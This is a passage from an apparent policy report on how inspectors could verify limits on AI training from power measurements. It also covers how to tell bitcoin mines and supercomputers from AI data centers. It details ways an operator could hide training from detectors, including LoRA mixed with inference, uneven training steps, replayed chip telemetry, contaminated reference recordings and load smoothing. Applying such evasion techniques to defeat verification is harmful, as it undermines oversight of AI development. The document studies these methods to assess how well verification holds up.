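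Training also causes longer interruptions. The software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which it can resume after a failure, and the chips may wait during the save. NERC's *Characterization and Risks of Emerging Large Loads* (2025), a white paper from the organization responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, reports that power draw fluctuates rapidly while large clusters save checkpoints, and that some AI sites rely on checkpoints instead of giving their chips battery backup. If a component fails, the whole job may have to stop and restart from the last checkpoint. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that a training site's power draw can fall within seconds toward its idle level, 20 to 25 percent of full power, and recover just as quickly. In hourly data, however, the same site looks like a steady industrial load.

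### The weaker rhythm of serving users

A chatbot's users send their questions at different times and want answers of different lengths. For each question, the chips first process the whole prompt, which takes a lot of computation and power. They then generate the answer piece by piece, which uses less power because the chips spend more of their time fetching data from memory. *From Servers to Sites* (2026), which models a whole site's power draw from measurements of single servers, describes inference as switching rapidly between these two states and idling. The software constantly adds new requests and removes finished ones, so the power draw doesn't rise and fall at regular intervals, and the fluctuations of separate servers partly cancel out.

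Power use from serving users should also rise and fall over the day, because people sleep. But the daily swing in power can be much smaller than the swing in requests. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (Li, 2026) uses 185 days of job records from Alibaba to estimate the power use of 155,410 GPUs that ran training, inference and software development. Estimated demand averaged about 56 megawatts, and the difference between the highest and lowest hour of a day averaged 3.4 megawatts, or 6 percent of average demand.

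This fleet's load was flat partly because it did so much besides serving users. Chips that hold a model ready for the next question also use a lot of power when few questions come in. Li had no power meter and assumed that these chips draw at least 43 percent of their rated power, which accounts for some of the flatness. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a flat daily load as a sign of training. A strong daily rhythm is better evidence that a site serves users, though the site could also be training at a constant rate in the background.

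### Experiments on single chips and small servers

Three experiments in 2026 tested whether software can identify training from a chip's physical activity. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, in machines with up to eight chips. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of the non-training runs.

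The researchers then tried to defeat the classifier. Over five rounds they invented 20 families of disguises, such as mixing training with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining, and each time tested the classifier on a family absent from its training data. Accuracy averaged 92 percent, but it fell below 90 percent on five families and to 43 percent on the hardest, which mixed inference with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added parameters and so leaves a fainter trace. A classifier trained on one model of data center chip was right more than 90 percent of the time on another, while one trained on consumer chips was often wrong more than half the time. An inspector would therefore need examples from similar hardware.

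The larger problem is that the site's operator controls the software that reads these values, and could replay readings from a day of permitted use while the chips did something else. Unless chip makers add hardware to protect the readings, an inspector needs a separate sensor.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200, a newer relative of the H100. They recorded 930 five-second traces at 10 million samples a second, covering 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updates the model's parameters, a step that inference doesn't have. Power dips because the update depends mostly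 on memory speed, which leaves the chip's processors less busy.

This signature is different from the pulse of a large training run, because a single chip has no others to wait for. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that on an A100, an older Nvidia chip that drew about 370 watts, the training cycle changed the power by only about 0.4 percent. We therefore can't assume that the high accuracy on single chips carries over to a meter for a whole building, because that meter loses the fine detail of each chip and instead picks up the pulse of thousands of chips together.

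Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. They tested the classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It detected at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent when the operator mixed LoRA with inference. Adding a rule that looks for the power dip raised this to at least 98 percent. They designed the rule for that disguise, so this result is weak evidence of how well the method would detect training under a new one.

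### Comparing a chip with its own past

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a GPU's supply current during the work an operator had declared, then looked for current that differed from that record. Unlike teaching software to recognize training, this doesn't require the inspector to anticipate every disguise. In 23.4 hours of measurements on one H200, the method flagged at least 99.9 percent of five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It caught all 188 periods of training inserted between periods of inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

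One false alarm in 8.8 hours is very good for a single chip, but at that rate, 10,000 chips with a sensor on each would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The experiment also used a tiny model, with 168 million parameters, and the operator did not tailor the disguises to the detector.

The method also depends on a complete reference recording with no training in it. If the inspector leaves out a kind of work that the operator later does, the system usually raises constant alarms, so the mistake is obvious. Including training is more dangerous. In one test, adding about 90 seconds of training to the 28-minute recording used to set the alarm threshold reduced detection of one kind of hidden training to zero. The system still recognized undisguised training, so checking it with a known training job would not have revealed the problem.

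### A meter for the whole site

A few meters on a building's power supply would be easier for an inspector to protect than thousands of probes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham studied this kind of metering with simulated data. At their simulated site, one main job used 90 percent of the AI power, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The detector had to classify the main job as training or inference.

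It looks for a regular pulse of about one cycle a second. The difficulty is that the pulse drifts, because chips overheat, networks become congested and every step waits for the slowest component. The method, which astronomers also use to search for gravitational waves, follows the drift:

1. It divides five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds.
2. For each piece, it calculates how strongly the power oscillates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz, compared with the typical strength in that range.
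3. It finds the path through all the pieces that best follows a strong oscillation without jumping too far in frequency.

score = average of (strength of the oscillation along the path − penalty for jumps in frequency)

A persistent pulse gives a high score even if it speeds up or slows down, while random fluctuations give a lower one because no smooth path can follow them. In one inference example, the best path scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

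The detector found at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs in a five-minute observation, with false alarms in 1 percent of observations without a main training run. The detection rate of a simpler test for a pulse at a fixed frequency fell from 98 percent to 23 percent when the pulse drifted moderately. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a 1 percent false-alarm rate still produces about three false alarms a day at each site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined evidence from a whole day, which reduced the false-alarm rate to roughly 0.1 percent per day.

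Most ways of disguising the pulse in power draw failed or made training much slower. The best one, varying the amount of work from step to step, hid training in 73 percent of five-minute periods and let 13 percent of runs escape detection for a whole day. But uneven steps make training less efficient, and a small test model needed 93 percent more computation to learn equally well.

Kimpson and colleagues conclude that hiding training is expensive. That is true of the largest runs, where doubling the computation might cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but much less true of runs near a limit as low as the draft treaty's. With 10,000 H100-equivalents, 93 percent more computation would lengthen a run of 10^24 FLOP from about 28 hours to 54, and an extra day would hardly deter a state determined to cheat.

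The table compares the four experiments. Accuracy counts all correct classifications, while detection counts only training that the system flagged, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

| Experiment | What it measured | Undisguised training | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1 to 8 chips, once a second | 98.2% accuracy, two classes | 43% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One chip, 10 million times a second | 97% accuracy, three classes | 48–88% detection, at least 98% with an extra rule |
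| Kimpson | One chip, 200,000 times a second | At least 99.9% detection | At least 99.9% detection, if the reference is sound |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated site, 20 times a second | At least 96% detection in five minutes | 27% detection in five minutes, 87% in a day |

The simulated result is the most relevant to a treaty and also the least certain. Published measurements support the training half of the simulation, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference half from descriptions of how serving software works and did not check it against real power readings. If real inference has more regular cycles than the simulated version, the detector will raise more false alarms. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) provides public power recordings of fine-tuning and inference on several chip models, sampled about every 100 milliseconds. These could improve the simulation, but a convincing test would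 need a real site with thousands of chips and an external meter.

### What a meter, a bill and a satellite can follow

Kimpson and colleagues found that a meter needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, to detect the pulse in power draw. When they averaged over one second, detection fell to 32 percent, because the high and low phases of a step largely cancel out.

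The power readings that operators already collect may be too coarse to tell training from serving users. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta site with about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. Its rack power supplies average their readings over one second, and the monitoring system records a value every few seconds. That is adequate for Meta's purpose of managing power safely, but an inspector who received only these records would probably miss a one-second pulse.

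| Source | Time resolution | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated site meter | Half a second or less | The pulse of training, plus slower changes |
| Ordinary rack records, as at Meta | A one-second average every few seconds | Long checkpoints and restarts, but little of the pulse |
| Utility scheduling data | 5 to 15 minutes | Long stoppages and the daily rhythm |
| Monthly electricity bill | One month | Total energy |
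| Thermal satellite image | One moment per pass | At best, the load at that moment |

A dedicated meter has to be installed on the data center's power supply, often inside the fence, so it requires the host state's consent or a spy. It is also useful only at a site the inspector already knows about. Choukse and colleagues mention that strong swings in power draw can make lights flicker elsewhere on the grid. Someone connected to the same local grid might therefore detect a very large training run without access to the site, but none of the experiments tested this.

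A monthly bill doesn't show how power draw varies from second to second. A site that draws a steady 80 megawatts and one that alternates between 60 and 100 for equal times both use 57,600 megawatt-hours in 30 days. The total could still be useful if the operator has declared how much inference the site performed, because training would use additional energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much computation could be hidden from such a check.

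Their answer depends on how much the energy per operation can vary. Chips use less energy for less precise numbers, at lower voltages and even for some data values. An operator can do the declared work efficiently, claim that it took more energy and use the difference for something else:

most hidden operations = (declared operations × range of energy per declared operation + uncertainty in other energy use) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

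The time left over on the chips sets a second limit on hidden work. Based on measurements from A100s, hidden work could in the worst case reach 116 percent of the chips' computing capacity for the period. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a less precise number format that runs faster than the declared one. Real schedules may not reach this upper bound, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy use could still hide at least 41 percent. The strictest additional checks, which included rerunning the declared work under known conditions, lowered the upper bound to 5.9 percent.

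Even 5.9 percent could exceed a limit in the draft treaty. A thousand H100s could perform at most about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 30 days in 16-bit arithmetic. If the A100 results applied to them, 41 percent would be about 10^24 operations, the treaty's limit for a training run, and 5.9 percent would be about 1.5 × 10^23, above its limit for post-training. An energy total can therefore reveal a declaration that is very wrong, but it isn't precise enough to enforce limits this low, even at a site of modest size.

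### Batteries and software that flatten the load

The pulse that would help an inspector also endangers the grid. Power plants and long transmission lines have natural frequencies, and a large load that pulses at one of those frequencies can make them oscillate more and more strongly. Choukse and colleagues cite an incident in January 2019, when a faulty generator in Florida caused an oscillation of about 200 megawatts that stopped only after the operator disconnected the generator. The synchronized part of a large training job's load could be larger than that. As an example of what utilities may require, Choukse and colleagues describe a limit on power fluctuations between 0.1 and 20 hertz, which covers the entire range that Kimpson and colleagues search for signs of training.

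Operators can reduce the fluctuations by giving the chips extra work whenever their power would otherwise fall. At the Meta site, Ardestani and colleagues run a small program on every chip to do useless arithmetic when the main job leaves room. The program can use nearly 800 watts per chip, slows training by less than 3 percent and turns on with a single setting. They report that it completely removed the training pulses in a test on a training job across the site. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* reports that the company uses similar software in real training jobs, partly because smoothing hardware in some newer Nvidia racks lasts only one or two years.

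The chips can also enforce a minimum power level. When Choukse and colleagues simulated a floor of 90 percent of rated power, energy use rose by 10.5 percent. Power would still fluctuate, since the chips could move between 90 percent and brief peaks of 110 percent. For a 100-megawatt job, they say this would be too much for a utility that allowed swings of only 10 megawatts. An inspector with a meter might therefore still detect the swings at a site that relied on this feature alone.

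Batteries waste less energy because they charge while the chips communicate and discharge while the chips compute. Choukse and colleagues recommend putting them in the racks and combining them with smoothing on the chips. The power supply proposed in *EasyRider* would also turn a sudden drop in a rack's load into a gradual change over tens of seconds. Such equipment could make a training job's power draw look almost flat from the grid.

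Kimpson and colleagues point out that an inspector could put the meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. This would work if one large battery served a building or a row of racks. If every rack had its own battery, the inspector would need many more meters, much closer to the chips. Moving the meter would not help against software like Meta's, because the chip uses the extra power.

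It is uncertain whether smoothing software would defeat the detector. In the simulations, partly filling the dips never hid a training run, because the detector can pick up a pulse that is hard to see on a chart. Meta's result comes from a real cluster, but its engineers were trying to protect electrical equipment and had no reason to look for traces that only a sensitive detector could find. Running the detector on power readings from a smoothed training job would settle much of the question, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

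Until then, a flat load is very weak evidence that a site isn't training. Smoothing is also no sign of cheating, since a law-abiding operator may need it to get a grid connection. A treaty could require operators to turn smoothing off during inspections, but at a site drawing hundreds of megawatts this might endanger the grid, and the operator could stop training before the inspection.

### Inference inside training, and training without a pulse

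Reinforcement learning, which developers use heavily in post-training, combines training and inference in one job. The model generates many answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Generating the answers is ordinary inference and can take much of the computing time, while the parameter updates may come in short bursts or run on a separate group of chips.

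None of the four detection experiments lists reinforcement learning among its workloads, though some of the disguises resemble it. Kimpson's detector found training that alternated with inference on the same chip, even when the training lasted only five seconds. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier also did well on ordinary training steps mixed into inference after being trained on other disguises. Sensors on the chips that perform the updates might therefore detect reinforcement learning. Detecting it with a site meter would probably be harder. If the model wrote answers for several minutes before each round of updates, the main cycle would be far slower than the cycles the detector searches for, and the updates might be too brief to stand out.

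Bulk inference can cause the opposite error, where serving is mistaken for training. A company may process millions of documents overnight or test a new model on thousands of questions, and this work doesn't follow users' daily habits. Kimpson and colleagues warn that such jobs can repeat the same synchronized operations and produce a pulse like that of training. Servers that only process prompts may do the same under constant load. Even a chip's power control can cause a regular oscillation, which Kimpson and colleagues measured at 0.31 to 0.45 hertz on an A100. A positive result therefore shows that the site has a persistent rhythm like that of training, but the inspector still has to find out what produces it.

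Synthetic data complicates the distinction between training and serving users. A developer can have one model write text and later train another model on it. Writing the text is inference, and a perfect classifier would label it that way, even if the text's only purpose is to improve a future model. Whether this work counts toward a training limit would depend on the treaty's wording, and inspectors could not use power readings to distinguish it from writing documents for customers.

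### Shared sites and divided runs

A cloud data center may run thousands of jobs for different customers. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) simulated a shared 10-megawatt site for training and fine-tuning, with job patterns from a research data center in Shanghai. At 80 percent utilization, the site ran about 10,120 jobs a day. Even with every server busy, it used only 7.3 megawatts, so an outsider who compared its electricity use with its capacity might wrongly conclude that a quarter of it was idle. All of these jobs involved training of some kind, but because the power draw of so many jobs rose and fell separately, the total would look much less like one large training run.

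A large run can still stand out from a mixture. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the detector found the main training run in every test that reduced its share of the site's AI power, even at 20 percent, though the other jobs were small. If several customers were each allowed to train models, the meter could detect the rhythms of their runs without showing which run belonged to which customer or how much computation each had used. An inspector would then need the operator's job records, or meters on separate parts of the building.

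Dividing one run among several sites also weakens the test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that advances in such distributed training could make the test ineffective. If sites exchange results only occasionally, their power draw doesn't have to rise and fall together. The chips within each site would normally still synchronize at every step, so a meter there might detect training even if it couldn't show that the site was part of a larger run. To show that, the inspector would have to compare all the sites, and undeclared sites would have no meter.

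### How AI computing divides

How suspicious a busy AI site should look also depends on what most AI chips are used for. The companies that build the most advanced models do not use most of the world's AI computing. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic probably more than 1 million. Google and Meta together owned roughly a third of the world total, but they divided it among their own advanced models, cloud customers and other internal work. It was unclear whether their leading AI teams used even half of that share.

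At the leading developers, the final training run that produces a released model takes a minority of the computing used for research and development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found new evidence for this after the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai went public. The rest goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never release. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to research and experiments. These estimates don't include the computing that serves users.

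Alibaba's records give a rough breakdown of power use across a whole fleet. By Li's estimate, high-priority training and bulk inference together accounted for 33 percent of the power used by computing jobs, and low-priority work of all kinds for 20 percent. Most of the remainder was high-priority work such as serving users and software development. Jobs labeled as training therefore used at most about 54 percent, and probably much less, since the first two groups also included inference. Other companies may divide their chips quite differently.

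The many experiments matter for a ban because a short experiment and the start of a prohibited run can produce the same pulse in power draw. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete more than 80 runs a day that are small enough for the draft treaty to allow without a report. To tell these from one prohibited run, an inspector would have to show that the same model was training throughout. The inspector can't show this from power readings alone, because a run can stop at a checkpoint and continue later.

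## Cryptocurrency mines and scientific supercomputers

An analyst could mistake cryptocurrency mining or scientific simulation for AI training, because both can use a lot of electricity in one place. The largest bitcoin mines draw as much power as a large AI data center, but their chips can't train a model. Scientific supercomputers are usually much smaller, but many use the same kinds of chips as AI data centers, and some have trained language models.

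### Chips that do only one thing

Bitcoin is a digital currency, and a network of computers records its payments in batches called blocks. To add a block, a miner combines the block's data with a trial number, runs the result through a fixed scrambling formula and checks whether the output is below a target. Nearly every attempt fails, so the miner changes the number and tries again. The first miner to succeed earns new bitcoins. No attempt depends on any other, so the machines in a mine need to exchange almost no data.

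Commercial bitcoin miners use ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits), chips with this one formula built into their wiring. An ASIC can make trillions of attempts a second, but it can't do the decimal arithmetic that a neural network needs.

Mistaking a mine for an AI data center could therefore lead an observer to greatly overstate the number of AI chips at a site. Earthjustice's *The Impacts of Cryptomining* reports that the Riot Platforms mine in Rockdale, Texas, used 450 megawatts in April 2023. If that were all IT power, then at 2.1 kilowatts per chip, the figure for a recent Nvidia system, it would imply about 215,000 AI chips, or 540,000 H100-equivalents, but the mine had none if it held only mining ASICs.

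Miners of other currencies have used more flexible chips. Until September 2022, they mined Ethereum mostly on GPUs, some of which can also train AI models. CoreWeave, now a large cloud company that rents out AI chips, started as an Ethereum miner (The Block, *Galaxy delivers 133 MW of critical IT load to CoreWeave*, 2026). So an analyst can rule out AI training at a mine only if they know what is being mined and with which chips.

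### Sheds, fans and the price of electricity

Cryptocurrency mines are much cheaper buildings than AI data centers. *Crypto mines are turning into AI factories* (Smolaks, 2025) reports that many have no ordinary server racks, and that some miners keep their machines outdoors under little more than a rain cover. A typical mine is a group of long sheds or shipping containers, with walls of fans that blow outside air past the machines. Satellite images taken from directly overhead show the long roofs or rows of containers, and usually the transformers beside them. The fan walls are vertical, so they are easier to see in pictures taken at an angle, from a drone or from the road.

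Another sign of a mine is a lack of backup power. If the grid fails, a mine normally stops, because it has no batteries, generators or fuel. The owner loses some bitcoins, but no customers depend on the mine running. A sharp satellite image can show that a site has no generators, though batteries may be indoors. Epoch AI has found that some of the largest AI data centers have far less backup power than their peak load, so missing generators don't prove that a site is a mine.

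Cooling equipment can also mislead an observer, because a mine that cools its machines by immersing them in liquid may have outdoor coolers much like those of an AI data center. Riot uses immersion cooling for mining machines in Texas and Kentucky, according to The Energy Mag's *Riot Platforms Details Q2 2026 Results* (2026).

The most distinctive feature of a mine is that it switches off when electricity is expensive. Electricity accounts for almost all of a mine's operating costs, so mining isn't worthwhile above a certain price. Riot Platforms (2026) says it pauses mining to take part in the Texas grid operator's programs for reducing demand, and receives credits on its power bills in return. The credits came to $21 million in the first quarter of 2026, or 29 percent of what Riot spent on power for its own mining, and $10 million, or 14 percent, in the second.

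Smolaks describes mining machines as running at close to 100 percent around the clock, as their owners would like. But Riot Platforms (2025) reported 86 percent utilization for the third quarter of 2025, when it also earned $31 million in power credits. Repairs may explain part of the gap.

The utility and the grid operator can see these pauses in their meter data. A foreign analyst could look for them by comparing thermal images with published electricity prices. A site that is hot on ordinary days and cold whenever prices jump is probably a mine, because an AI company with billions of dollars in chips would rather pay for the electricity than leave them idle.

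This test works only where a mine saves or earns money by switching off. A mine with a fixed electricity price and no credits for switching off has little reason to stop. AI training can also pause, so a cheater could imitate a mine. Running the machines 86 percent of the time would make a training run take about 16 percent longer, a small delay in exchange for looking harmless.

### The thermal image of Rockdale

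On December 16, 2025, SatVu (2025) released a thermal image, with a resolution of 3.5 meters, of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale. Chillers, transformers and electrical yards were visible from their heat, and SatVu said the pattern showed which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. Lagonsin (2026) repeated these claims to the data center industry in January in *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*.

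SatVu's description of the image as "near-real-time" is misleading. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that HotSat-1, the company's first satellite, took the image before its camera failed. The camera failed in December 2023, so the picture was about two years old when SatVu released it. The company had no working satellite at the time and was promoting its next one.

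There is some doubt about which mine the image shows. SatVu did not name it, though *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* mentions that Riot has a 700-megawatt mine in Rockdale. Earthjustice lists a second large mine in the town, owned by Bitdeer, which used 170 megawatts in April 2023.

The sections might have been dormant because Riot was waiting for machines, or because it had switched off part of the site that day to earn credits. SatVu's announcement gives no date or time for the picture, so readers can't compare it with the price of electricity in Texas at that moment.

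SatVu already knew that the site was a bitcoin mine. It could not have learned this from the heat, because warm transformers beside an AI data center would have looked much the same. An analyst with only the image could tell only that part of a large electrical site was running.

### Miners with new tenants

Bitcoin miners own industrial land with large, working power connections, which AI companies badly want. Since about 2020, several miners have leased or rebuilt their sites for AI, including Core Scientific, Applied Digital and Crusoe, the developer of the Stargate site in Abilene. Three Texas sites show how much of such a change is visible from outside.

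**Denton.** Core Scientific opened its Denton site as a bitcoin mine in 2022, according to Baxtel's *Core Scientific*, and later converted the mining buildings into data halls for CoreWeave. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* dates the start of the work to November 2024, from a state construction record. The AI capacity then grew as follows:

| Date | IT power for AI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 8 MW | Company disclosure |
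| December 2025 | 67 MW | Company disclosure |
| March 2026 | 131 MW | Earnings call, after a February image showed three buildings largely finished and others under construction |
| July 2026 | 262 MW | Earnings call, and an image with seven buildings and no construction work visible |

Epoch AI estimates that the first 8 megawatts at Denton powered 8,000 H100-equivalents, 500 times the draft treaty's limit for an undeclared site and enough to reach its upper training threshold in about 35 hours. Core Scientific had announced the conversion, but an analyst using a 2024 list of data centers would have found Denton under bitcoin mines and might have looked no further.

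The site's electricity use was also due to change. According to a news report relayed by the blog The Million Dollar Way (2025), Denton would no longer reduce its load when prices were high, and would add backup generators and batteries. If so, it would lose two of the signs that a site is a mine at about the same time.

The conversion of Helios, in Afton, West Texas, involved far more visible changes. The digital-assets company Galaxy bought the site in 2022, when it was a 180-megawatt mine. According to Epoch AI's *Coreweave Helios*, the visible work began in May 2025, when land was being cleared for more buildings. By late August, concrete pads for generators and steel frames for chillers had appeared. An image from April 2026 shows a white-roofed hall with rows of equipment on both sides, and by June 17 all the cooling equipment and generators were in place.

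It was harder to tell when the computers started. Galaxy announced on July 6 that it had delivered 133 megawatts of IT capacity to CoreWeave. Epoch AI had seen construction continuing around the building in June and, allowing time to install chips, expected full operation on August 30. IIR Energy, a commercial database, listed a start date of November 30.

*Drone Imagery Confirms Helios 1 DC01 at Afton Is Operational* (SynMax, 2026) reports that a drone's thermal camera showed hot fans along the hall's rows of cooling equipment on July 31. SynMax had estimated from the progress of construction that the hall would start running in early October. It explains that a converted mine already has buildings and a power connection, which leaves less change for its satellite monitoring to detect. SynMax sells drone flights and so has an interest in the result, but the hot fans are good evidence that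 the hall was running that day. They don't show how many of its chips were on.

Rockdale, the site that SatVu probably photographed, now hosts both mining and AI. Riot leased 25 megawatts of IT capacity there to the chip maker AMD and delivered it between January and May 2026. According to Blockspace's *Riot inks AI hosting deal with AMD*, Riot planned to put this capacity in an existing building for $3.6 million per megawatt. New construction for its next tenant should cost $11 million to $12 million per megawatt. The two projects are not identical, but reusing a building probably involves less construction that a satellite could detect.

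Riot will build for its next tenant on land that it bought this year and had cleared and graded by August (Riot Platforms, 2026). The first 96 megawatts are due in December 2027 and the full 191 in June 2028. Riot calls the tenant a "leading frontier AI lab", and Bloomberg identified it as Anthropic, according to The Block's *Riot Platforms stock jumps 25% after-hours on $9.1 billion AI deal* (2026).

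An analyst watching the cleared land would therefore notice the AI data center that won't open for another year but could easily miss the one already running. Those 25 megawatts are less than 4 percent of the site's 700, but they could power recent Nvidia chips equivalent to about 30,000 H100s.

### Why the old label can't be trusted

Calling a site an AI data center can be as misleading as calling it a mine. Lake Mariner, in New York State, is in Epoch AI's database because of its AI buildings. But Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* quotes the site's owner, TeraWulf, as saying that on September 30, 2025, the site had 245 megawatts of bitcoin mining and 22.5 megawatts of "HPC", the company's term for its AI business. Counting the whole site as AI would have overstated its AI power almost twelvefold.

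A company's own description may be no more reliable, since it can reflect the business the company wants to have. Smolaks reports that in 2024 Applied Digital removed every mention of cryptocurrency from its website while it still had more than 100 megawatts of mining. It then announced a 250-megawatt AI campus at Ellendale, North Dakota, where it had been mining.

The safest approach is to label each building separately and date each label. This is possible at Lake Mariner because the new halls look different from a mine. Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* reports that in July 2026 one hall looked complete, a second was still getting its row of generators, and a third had some of its rooftop coolers but no generators. A drone video from May had already shown cooling units running at the first hall. If a mine were converted inside its old shed, the analyst would have to rely more on construction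 records and deliveries.

Outside observers may also find no new request for grid power at an old cryptocurrency mine, because the site is already connected. Riot advertises its power as fully approved and energized. This saves a tenant years of waiting, and it would spare a government from explaining why it needed so much electricity.

Even a correct and recent label doesn't show whether a site is used for training, because Epoch AI also counts sites that only run models as AI data centers.

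### Supercomputers with the same chips

TeraWulf's abbreviation, HPC, stands for high-performance computing, which is also the scientific term for supercomputer work. Smolaks finds that data centers for AI training have more in common with supercomputing sites than with ordinary corporate data centers, because of their very dense racks, liquid cooling and oversized power equipment.

The TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, lists the power many machines use during a standard test. The table shows the power of four national supercomputers from the November 2025 list and adds the first AI building at Helios. The supercomputers' H100-equivalents are calculated from their chip counts and the manufacturers' figures for 8-bit arithmetic.

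| Machine | Power | Accelerators | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, United States | 29.7 MW | About 44,000 AMD MI300A | 44,000 |
| Frontier, United States | 24.6 MW | About 37,600 AMD MI250X | 7,000 |
| JUPITER, Germany | 15.8 MW | About 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | 24,000 |
| Alps, Switzerland | 7.1 MW | About 10,800 Nvidia GH200 | 11,000 |
| Helios, first AI building | 132 MW | Nvidia B200 (estimated) | 160,000 |

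Size is the clearest difference. Of the machines near the top of that list, Aurora in Illinois used the most power, at 38.7 megawatts, while Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 in June 2026 was 946 megawatts. A site that uses several hundred megawatts is therefore very unlikely to be a conventional supercomputer. This may change, because governments are starting to build on the same scale as AI companies. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced Solstice, a planned machine for science and AI with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. That would be about 250,000 H100-equivalents, the same number as at Denton.

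Even today's supercomputers are large relative to a limit as low as the draft treaty's. El Capitan could reach 10^24 FLOP in about six and a half hours at half its 8-bit peak. It exceeds the 16-chip limit for undeclared sites by a factor of more than 2,000.

Cooling doesn't separate the two uses either. All four supercomputers in the table pipe liquid to their racks, as the newest AI data centers do. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which runs El Capitan, expanded its computing center to 85 megawatts, nearly three times what El Capitan uses, partly to install a new machine before retiring the old one. An estimate of El Capitan's power use based on the center's cooling towers could therefore be far too high. An estimate for Alps might be too low, because it uses cold water from Lake Lugano and needs much less outdoor cooling equipment. JUPITER sits in about 50 prefabricated container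 modules, so containers aren't a sure sign of a mine.

### A forecast one day, a language model the next

Traditional scientific computing differs from AI in its arithmetic. A simulation of the climate or of an explosion usually needs 64-bit numbers, because small rounding errors can grow over millions of steps. AI training works well with 16 or even 8 bits. Chip makers have begun to design for one or the other. Nvidia's H100 can perform up to 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, but the newer Blackwell Ultra can perform little more than 1 trillion.

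If purchase records showed that a supposed climate center had bought only Blackwell Ultra chips, the analyst would have good reason to doubt that the center was built for climate research. This wouldn't be proof, because programmers can imitate 64-bit arithmetic with several less precise operations, and climate scientists now train AI models too. A center with older chips such as the H100 could plausibly run climate simulations or train AI.

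Alps has done both. The Swiss weather service uses it for forecasts, and in September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, a language model that they had trained on it. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token:

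6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is six times the draft treaty's upper limit, on a publicly owned scientific machine that uses about 7 megawatts. The training was lawful, and the Swiss published the results. But it required no new cooling towers or bigger substation, and to an analyst outside it would have looked like ordinary use of a supercomputer.

Power readings might help, but large simulations could be mistaken for training. Many of them advance in small steps of simulated time, and the chips exchange results after each step, much as they do in training. A site meter could therefore pick up a regular pulse in power draw from a weather model. Gargiulo and Kulp's sensor could tell training from other computing, but only on a single chip.

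Job records would show what a supercomputer is being used for better than any outside measurement. They list who used the machine, for how long and usually with which program. Universities might share them with an inspector, but a weapons laboratory would be more reluctant. El Capitan's main purpose is to simulate nuclear weapons, and the United States is very unlikely to let Chinese inspectors study the machine's job records.

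Public rankings don't reliably identify scientific supercomputers. China has stopped submitting its fastest machines to the TOP500, so a large Chinese supercomputer may be missing from the list for reasons unrelated to AI. The list also includes some commercial systems, such as Eagle, a Microsoft cloud machine built from H100s that ranked fifth in November 2025.

The table compares these uses with AI training. It also covers serving users, because the owner of a converted mine or a shared supercomputer could say that is why the site is busy.

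| Use | Visible marks | Load pattern | What would separate it from AI training | How that mark fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining | Sheds or containers, fan walls, few or no generators | Steady, with pauses when electricity is expensive | ASICs; pauses that follow the price | The chips are out of sight, and training can pause too |
| Mining and AI on one site | New coolers and generators near old sheds | A mixture of both | Recent evidence for each building | AI chips may be inside an old mining building |
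| Scientific simulation | Liquid cooling, often at a laboratory or university, usually under 40 MW | Many separate jobs, or one with regular steps | Job records; chips suited to 64-bit arithmetic | Records may be secret, and the same chips can train models |
| Serving users | The same as for training | Irregular, sometimes with a daily rhythm | No strong, regular pulse | Bulk jobs can pulse, and smoothing can hide training |

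## A worked case: Huawei's data center campus at Horinger

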